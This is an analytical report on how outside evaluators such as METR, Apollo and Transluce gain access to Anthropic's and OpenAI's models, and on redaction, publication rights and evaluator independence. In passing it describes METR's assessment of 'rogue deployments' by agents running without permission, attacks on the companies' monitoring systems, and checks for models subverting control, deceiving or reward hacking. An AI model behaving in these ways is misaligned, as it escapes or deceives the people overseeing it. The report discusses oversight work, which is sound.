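The evidence also included the models' architecture (the design of the network) and statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. METR used both to judge how reliably the written reasoning showed what the models were doing. METR also drew on its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated.

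METR summarised its evidence in six key facts, grouped under means, motive and opportunity. They bear on whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months.

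METR first prepared a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, published in May. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, to correct details or add information. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether any companies started the pilot besides the four that finished. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so unreported withdrawals could make the industry look safer than it is.

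METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies also affected the report. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It probably had to do this to get four competitors to take part. As a result, the report is much more useful for judging the industry than for finding out which of the four was the most careless.

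In its *Progress Report* to supporters, METR says the depth of its access and the breadth of its analysis let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects. This is plausible, but the bound still depends partly on what the companies told METR about their own systems, and METR had only a month to look into four of them. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

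### METR's team inside Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026 makes METR less dependent on prepared answers. The six team members have desks, company laptops and access to internal tools and systems. They can observe from inside how a model is trained and how its safeguards work, instead of receiving a finished model to test.

Anthropic describes METR's access as roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model will not act as people intend. "Employee-like" access here means the access of employees who assess risk, which may be quite different from that of an engineer who designs or trains the models. If Anthropic kept something from its own risk teams, METR would probably not see it either.

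Anthropic withholds a small number of predefined categories of information from outside evaluators. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. It says it withholds architecture information because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak something by accident. It considers the damage from such a leak high and the relevance to risk assessment usually low. Where the relevance is high, it says it will share the information after explicit internal approval.

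The Frontier Risk Report suggests that such cases will come up, because METR used information about the models' architecture in that report to decide how much to trust their written reasoning. The exception for relevant information could therefore matter a good deal, and Anthropic decides when to make it.

The arrangement covers a six-person team under an enforceable contract. The team must keep its work separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but hampers the assessment, since the team cannot freely consult METR's other specialists about a puzzling result. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

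Anthropic has defined three tiers of engagement with outside evaluators. METR is at the highest tier and is the only evaluator with that much access. At the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrowly defined investigation, and the evaluator can publish only with Anthropic's approval. At the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

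Anthropic's other partnerships, including those with Accenture and SecureBio, are at an early stage and provide less information and weaker publication rights than METR has. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader access after that. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators at the highest tier, each publishing its own analysis. Until then, no other outside team could notice if METR's six people misread something inside Anthropic.

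### OpenAI's priorities and its four pilots

OpenAI published its own plan for outside assessors on September 22, 2026. It named four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The plan begins with the "safety claim", a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence. The claim should state which risks and conditions it covers, what it assumes and where its limits are. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must state the risk that remains.

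One of the four areas is assessing these safety cases at every stage from training to public release. OpenAI expects several assessors to assess different parts according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. They would also examine whether training rewards deception, "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) or getting around restrictions.

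On safeguards, OpenAI wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its protections withstand jailbreaks and stop its models from seriously helping with cyber or biological attacks. It also wants authorised, realistic tests of how AI agents interact with access controls, sandboxes (isolated environments for running them) and detection systems. The principles include giving a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

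Starting from a stated claim makes it easier to work out what access an assessor needs, and harder for a developer to reinterpret the claim afterwards. But the developer writes the claims, so if nobody at OpenAI has thought of a risk, there will be no claim about it, and it could fall outside every assessor's scope. OpenAI's document does say that access should enable assessors to identify risks the company may have missed, but they would need some freedom to look outside the safety case to do that.

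The November agreements are much closer to defined projects than to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors and sets out common protocols, including a secure on-site workspace, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods to deal with conflicts of interest. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can access model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and technical documentation, and can talk to the staff responsible.

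Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its goal as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. The team will assess four claims, in two stages:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it do not bring it out.
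- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason about it, the reasoning would be detectable.

In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo will also see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will have tools and computing power for its own tests. This is close to what Apollo asked for in its proposal for training-run assessments, so the pilot should show whether an outside team can learn much from such material.

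METR's main project at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and examine records of the model's attempts at tasks, along with the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities for the search within the agreed limits.

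The choice of run is a point in OpenAI's favour, because a company that has to hand over its largest run has less room to pick one it already knows to be clean. OpenAI and METR have reached a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings will go first to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a team whose findings go mainly to the developer does less to help outsiders judge that developer.

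Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses after the main phase of training to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. From early December, its staff have six weeks on site with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tests on the available models.

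OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also approach the committee directly. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

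Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Several safety researchers shared Mowshowitz's complaint that the November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said only two of the four really seemed able to talk to employees.

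Under Apollo's terms, its team can talk to employees on a list that OpenAI approves in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can seek an official statement about things they learn informally. But the requirement to bring OpenAI in is likely to discourage employees who are worried about its safety work, since they may not want the company to know about the conversation.

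OpenAI, like Anthropic, points to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation, and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Training checkpoints and data from an unreleased model are much more than most outside testers had a year earlier, and METR can follow its own leads within its chosen run. But Anthropic's arrangement is better suited to finding a problem that nobody thought to cover in an agreement.

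### Employees, embedded evaluators and bank examiners

The table compares an employee who assesses risk for a developer with the outside teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. What an employee sees varies by company and job, so the employee column describes a typical case.

| | Employee who assesses risk | METR's team at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | The internal models and tools the job requires | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints and monitoring records, depending on the project |
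| Documents | Internal documents and staff messages, with some restrictions | Broad access, without privileged material and normally without architecture information | Material selected for the project; no internal Slack |
| Meetings and conversations | Colleagues across the company, formally or informally | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague | Varies; Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list |
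| Customer data | Only if the role requires it | Excluded | Not among the resources OpenAI has listed |
| Duration | Usually open-ended | Continuing, under a contract | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Who can revoke access | The employer | Anthropic, within the terms of the contract | OpenAI, within the terms of each agreement |

The last row shows a problem with Anthropic's favourite comparison, which likens its evaluators to resident bank examiners. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks to notice early if a bank's risk-taking threatens the public. The day-to-day work is similar in that both kinds of team sit among the staff, read internal records, and try to judge the risk without relying on the company's own summary.

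But United States federal law lets examiners of national banks examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, without an invitation from the bank. The bank cannot limit the examination to one project or end it after six weeks. An evaluator at a frontier AI developer has only the rights it negotiated with the company it is examining.

A federal statute lets American banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege. A developer that gives such documents to a private nonprofit has no equivalent protection, and could have to hand them over in a later lawsuit. Anthropic's exclusion of privileged material is therefore reasonable under current law, even though lawyers' advice about a serious incident might be very useful to an evaluator.

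Anthropic also uses the comparison to explain why it withholds its architecture, since examiners and evaluators both work with several competing companies. But the banking precedent supports disclosure. Bank examiners routinely see the confidential business of competing banks, and a bank cannot refuse them information on that ground. Federal law instead makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. With a private evaluator, a developer's secrets are protected only by a contract and the evaluator's reputation, which is a good reason both for Anthropic's caution and for wanting a law.

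The public may learn more from METR than it would from a bank supervisor, whose examination reports are mostly confidential. A supervisor can keep its findings secret and still be effective because it can make a bank change its practices. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so it depends on being able to tell the public what it found.

Voluntary pledges do not fill this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks even OpenAI's limited pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, which suggests it settles little about access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, funding and independence.

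## Confidentiality, redaction and the right to publish

The evidence that would best support an evaluator's conclusions is often what a developer most wants to keep private. Training records and accounts of failed safeguards, for example, contain details that help an evaluator but could also help a competitor or an attacker.

Confidentiality matters more for some safety questions than for others. An evaluator can usually show that a model is capable of something dangerous by publishing a transcript with the worst steps redacted. But showing that a company's research is speeding up requires figures on how efficiently the company trains its models, and a rival could learn a lot from those.

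Anthropic wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) puts much more weight on the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so any verdict depends on difficult scientific judgements. Outside scientists have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and make those judgements themselves.

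Cotra also thinks publishing evidence would expose bad evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Competitors would benefit too, because they find it legally and socially awkward to swap details in private and mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. This last argument is strong for safety methods but weak for methods of making models more capable, which could increase risk if rivals copied them.

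### Terms to agree before the work starts

The evaluator and the developer need to agree on which information the developer can redact. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded team learns. A short list of categories, such as customer data and model architecture, leaves far more to publish. Even then, a developer could use a category like "commercially sensitive" to redact an embarrassing safety failure just before a product launch. An evaluator should ask for a clause that rules out embarrassment as a ground for redaction.

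They also need to agree on who decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. In METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic could decide this alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator could instead ask for a neutral lawyer to settle disputes, or at least for a written reason for each redaction.

Without a deadline, a developer can hold up a report by not replying. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report saw a draft one week before publication. METR's staff finished an assessment at Anthropic on October 29 and published it on November 5, so a short deadline seems workable even for a heavily redacted report. The agreement can treat silence after the deadline as consent.

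The most valuable term may be the evaluator's right to say that the developer removed something, and whether it mattered. Without it, readers cannot tell a thin report from a strong one that the developer has cut. But METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Delaying publication is reasonable when the evaluator has found a weakness that attackers could use. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, 2026, and METR published the results on October 22. OpenAI said it had by then patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. An agreement could give the evaluator a chance to retest before the delay ends.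 The agreement also needs to set a final date for the delay, because a developer that could keep extending it could block publication indefinitely.

Finally, the evaluator may want to show the redacted evidence to someone with power over the company. Transluce, for example, has the right to approach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A right to brief a government would go further, since an agency or legislature could act on evidence that the public never sees.

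Lawmakers may ask for the evidence anyway. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about AI agent incidents. After the November assessment came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought Congress should want the full version. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for legal demands such as subpoenas, but it is still worth agreeing in advance how much notice the evaluator must give the developer before complying.

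### The terms in force

OpenAI used to have much more control over what METR published about its models. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes this as a departure from METR's usual practice. However, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The table compares the main terms since then.

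| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, though a company could withdraw before approving the use of its information | The company's own non-public information |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | In effect, anything |
| SecureBio's trial review for Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | In effect, anything |
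| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | METR | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Anthropic's middle tier of evaluators | The evaluator | Some information |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic must approve | In effect, anything |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR | Any non-public information |
| OpenAI's four pilots, from November 2026 | The assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

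Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that METR's embedded team publishes, as 春夏冬 reported, and METR can comment publicly on any redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but the "confidential information" OpenAI could remove could be much broader than Anthropic's predefined list. Many commercial contracts define the term as anything a visitor learns on the premises, which would let OpenAI remove nearly all of an assessor's evidence. The definition in each contract therefore matters more than the promise of independent publication.

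### How METR reports redactions

METR's reports now often begin with a redaction summary, a short statement of whether the company removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. In the summary for the METR Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

A developer may also redact its own risk report before publishing it, and a reviewer who has read the full version can judge whether the cuts were fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, used four criteria:

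- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the developer gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any of the removed text bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

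Anthropic had removed five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought this reason was fair, although one of the four was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would also have cited operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

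The materiality test applies only to METR's disagreements with Anthropic, so a redacted passage that led METR to agree would not count. METR addressed this gap by adding that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions overall. Other evaluators who use the criteria would do better to ask whether the redacted text affected any conclusion, favourable or not.

The criteria also apply only to text that the developer wrote into its report and then removed. Anthropic gave METR other information in private correspondence, some of which changed METR's assessment. METR did not review whether the report should have included this information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that people had then done a basic check of those tasks. Together with other scan results, this led METR to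 downgrade its concern from a significant issue to a minor one.

In its May 2026 review of a later Anthropic report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but it noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. A report without redactions can therefore depend more on non-public evidence than one with five redactions.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

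The November 2026 assessment is the clearest example so far of a developer granting deep access and then redacting much of what the evaluator learned. METR wanted to know whether the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI itself.

For eleven weeks from August 12, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

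Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. METR said that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Readers can follow the benchmark part of the argument best. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did before.

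Unreleased models affected this result. METR could put them on the same timeline as public models because it had the dates when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

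A reader with only the benchmarks could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled. METR's central estimate also depended on evidence the public cannot see.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

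In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may not produce a useful result.

METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back Anthropic's progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

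### Why Anthropic redacted so much

The strongest evidence about how fast a company is improving its models comes from the details of how it improves them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

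Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. Publishing a guide to faster AI research might have increased the risk METR was trying to assess. But the same reason could justify removing almost any good evidence about acceleration, and METR reported the reason without endorsing it. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed only what it had to or could have let METR give rough ranges instead of exact figures.

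Anthropic also had a broader right to redact than under the terms it announced on October 15, two months after this work began. The narrower terms might not have made much difference here, because any developer would probably include details of training methods in its protected categories. An evaluator that takes on a question like this should expect heavy redaction and negotiate specifically over the few measurements it will most need to publish.

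Anthropic also limited the assessment midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. Such a check would help anyone trying to verify a promise to slow down, and because METR disclosed that it was dropped, readers at least know that nobody outside the company has done it.

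### What a reader can still learn

Readers of a redacted report can check each conclusion against the evidence the evaluator was able to publish. METR's assessment includes the uncertainties and alternative assumptions in its benchmark analysis, so a statistician could criticise that analysis. The 80% figure is METR's guess, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence behind it. The conclusion about bottlenecks may matter most for predicting what happens next, but readers have the least evidence for judging it because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

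The redacted evidence may be no more alarming than the published part. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". It is also unclear which way Anthropic's interests would have influenced the redactions. Chan and Huamani reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and news of rapid progress might please investors even if it worried others.

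An evaluator with access to a private document can also tell the public when the published version gives a different impression, as METR did with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

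METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its companion review of the risk report, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's wording was literally true, so a reader with only the public document would have had no reason to question it. To its credit, Anthropic let METR discuss the private figures when it could have redacted them.

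Some of METR's conclusions will become easier to check with time. As Anthropic releases more models, outsiders can see whether their scores still follow the faster trend. An agreement could also require the developer to reconsider each redaction after a fixed period, since a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year.

### How evaluators protect what they learn

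Developers will share less with evaluators who might leak. In February 2026 METR described a system of six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to material that only the staff on one project may see. Staff start the names of documents and Slack channels with the level, so nobody has to remember it. Each non-public model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can run it or read its outputs.

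METR also trains new staff one-to-one, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. In its policy, METR warns them about less obvious leaks. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. An employee who confirms that METR does *not* have access to one model gives a clue about the others. A bet on a public prediction market can also reveal inside knowledge.

The same policy limits what METR's staff can say about developers. They must base their comments on public information and avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to some capability, except in official communications. A researcher who knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is misleading may therefore have to keep quiet. Because METR cannot rely on informal remarks to correct the record, the right to publish official reports is even more important.

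These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in the following months, both of which METR (2026) described in detail in August. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked the agent for its API key, the credential that let it use an AI company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

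METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have alerted METR, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR's practice of keeping sensitive access separate limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models.

The second incident could have been much more serious. In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers were using AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and had tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database should have contained only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included some sensitive model data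 by mistake.

An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR had taken down nearly all its public services after the tip, but put the vulnerable one back online a few days later without noticing the problem. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

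METR had strict rules for handling sensitive data, but they could not protect data that was in the wrong place. A developer might reasonably conclude that its most sensitive records should stay on its own machines. Anthropic gives METR's embedded team company laptops, which helps because someone who breaks into METR's systems cannot steal records that METR does not hold. But a developer that manages an evaluator's laptop may also be able to see what the evaluator is reading. The evaluator should find out whether it can before investigating anything the developer would not want examined.

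## Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator with deep access and the right to publish may still go easy on a developer, because it needs the work or because its staff like the people they are evaluating. Independence has several parts, and an evaluator can have some of them and lack others. A reader can ask the following about any named evaluator:

- **Ownership:** Does the developer own any of the evaluator, or help choose the people who run it?
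- **Money:** Would the evaluator lose income if it published a damning report? Free use of the developer's models counts as income, and so does a donation from someone with a stake in the developer.
- **Other business:** Does the evaluator or its parent company sell to the developer, buy from it or resell its products? If so, is that business worth more than the evaluation?
- **Personal ties:** Would a financial auditor with the same friendships, relationships or former jobs have to withdraw?
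- **Control of the text:** Who approves the final wording?
- **Freedom from retaliation:** What could the developer do to the evaluator, or to employees who helped it, in the week after an unflattering report?

The questions about money and personal ties are the hardest to answer, because readers must rely on what evaluators disclose. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that did them and, where possible, to their funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some had received money from developers they helped evaluate.

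A developer's control over the text can vary between reports on it by the same evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on October 20, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic could redact METR's November 5 reports but not block them. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had been able to review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed the terms for each report.

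### Anthropic's partnership with Accenture

The September 2026 partnership between Anthropic and Accenture raises the most obvious questions about whether financial and other business ties compromise an evaluator's independence. Accenture's Faculty business will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic wrote that both companies "expect" to invest $1 billion each over five years, though news reports called this a commitment.

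Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. This is a reasonable argument for starting with direct payment, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If even a tenth of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would have $100 million to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

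The companies were also doing business together long before this. In December 2025 they set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, a rollout Amodei called "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic said the two would also develop products for regulated industries such as banking and health care. Accenture offers its clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

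Accenture buys Claude, sells services built on it, and will now help judge whether it is safe. A finding that Claude is dangerous could hurt Accenture's sales. Investors seem to have liked the deal. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement.

American law would not allow this combination in financial auditing. Since 2002, it has barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to public companies they audit. Congress passed the rule after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit.

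Accenture has some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. It could survive losing Anthropic as a client, and Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, announced eight days before the one with Anthropic according to TechInformed, so its AI business does not depend on Claude alone. But a company that does valuable business with a developer as both buyer and seller has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with it. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), which could mean judging the competitors of a company whose products it sells.

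The case for choosing Accenture rests mainly on its size and its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which may well help it find faults that a research nonprofit would miss. But Anthropic gives it weaker publication rights than it gives METR, and by the tests above its work is closer to paid consulting than to independent evaluation. Accenture could improve on this by publishing what it earns from Anthropic for each kind of work, and by making sure that nobody who sells Claude services can affect the pay or promotion of Faculty's evaluators.

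### METR's funding and social ties

METR does much better on funding and other business. It is a nonprofit that relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

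METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised around $71 million in commitments. That is a lot for a nonprofit of its size, but only about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest in an average year of the Accenture plan.

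Developers do give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An attacker with a stolen METR key used $600,000 worth of free credits, which gives some idea of the scale. METR could probably buy some of these tokens with its new money, but a developer could still slow METR's research by withdrawing free credits.

METR's personal ties are a bigger weakness. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

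### Gyges's argument against METR

These ties are the first premise of SE Gyges's September 2026 essay, which argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic. Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they, or the managers who control their careers, had lived with or dated the people being audited. By that standard, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

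The best evidence against favoritism is that METR has published criticisms of Anthropic's risk report and monitoring system, which an evaluator protecting its friends would probably not have done. But friendship could have a subtler effect, such as making an evaluator quicker to accept an innocent explanation, and readers cannot see the questions METR decided not to pursue.

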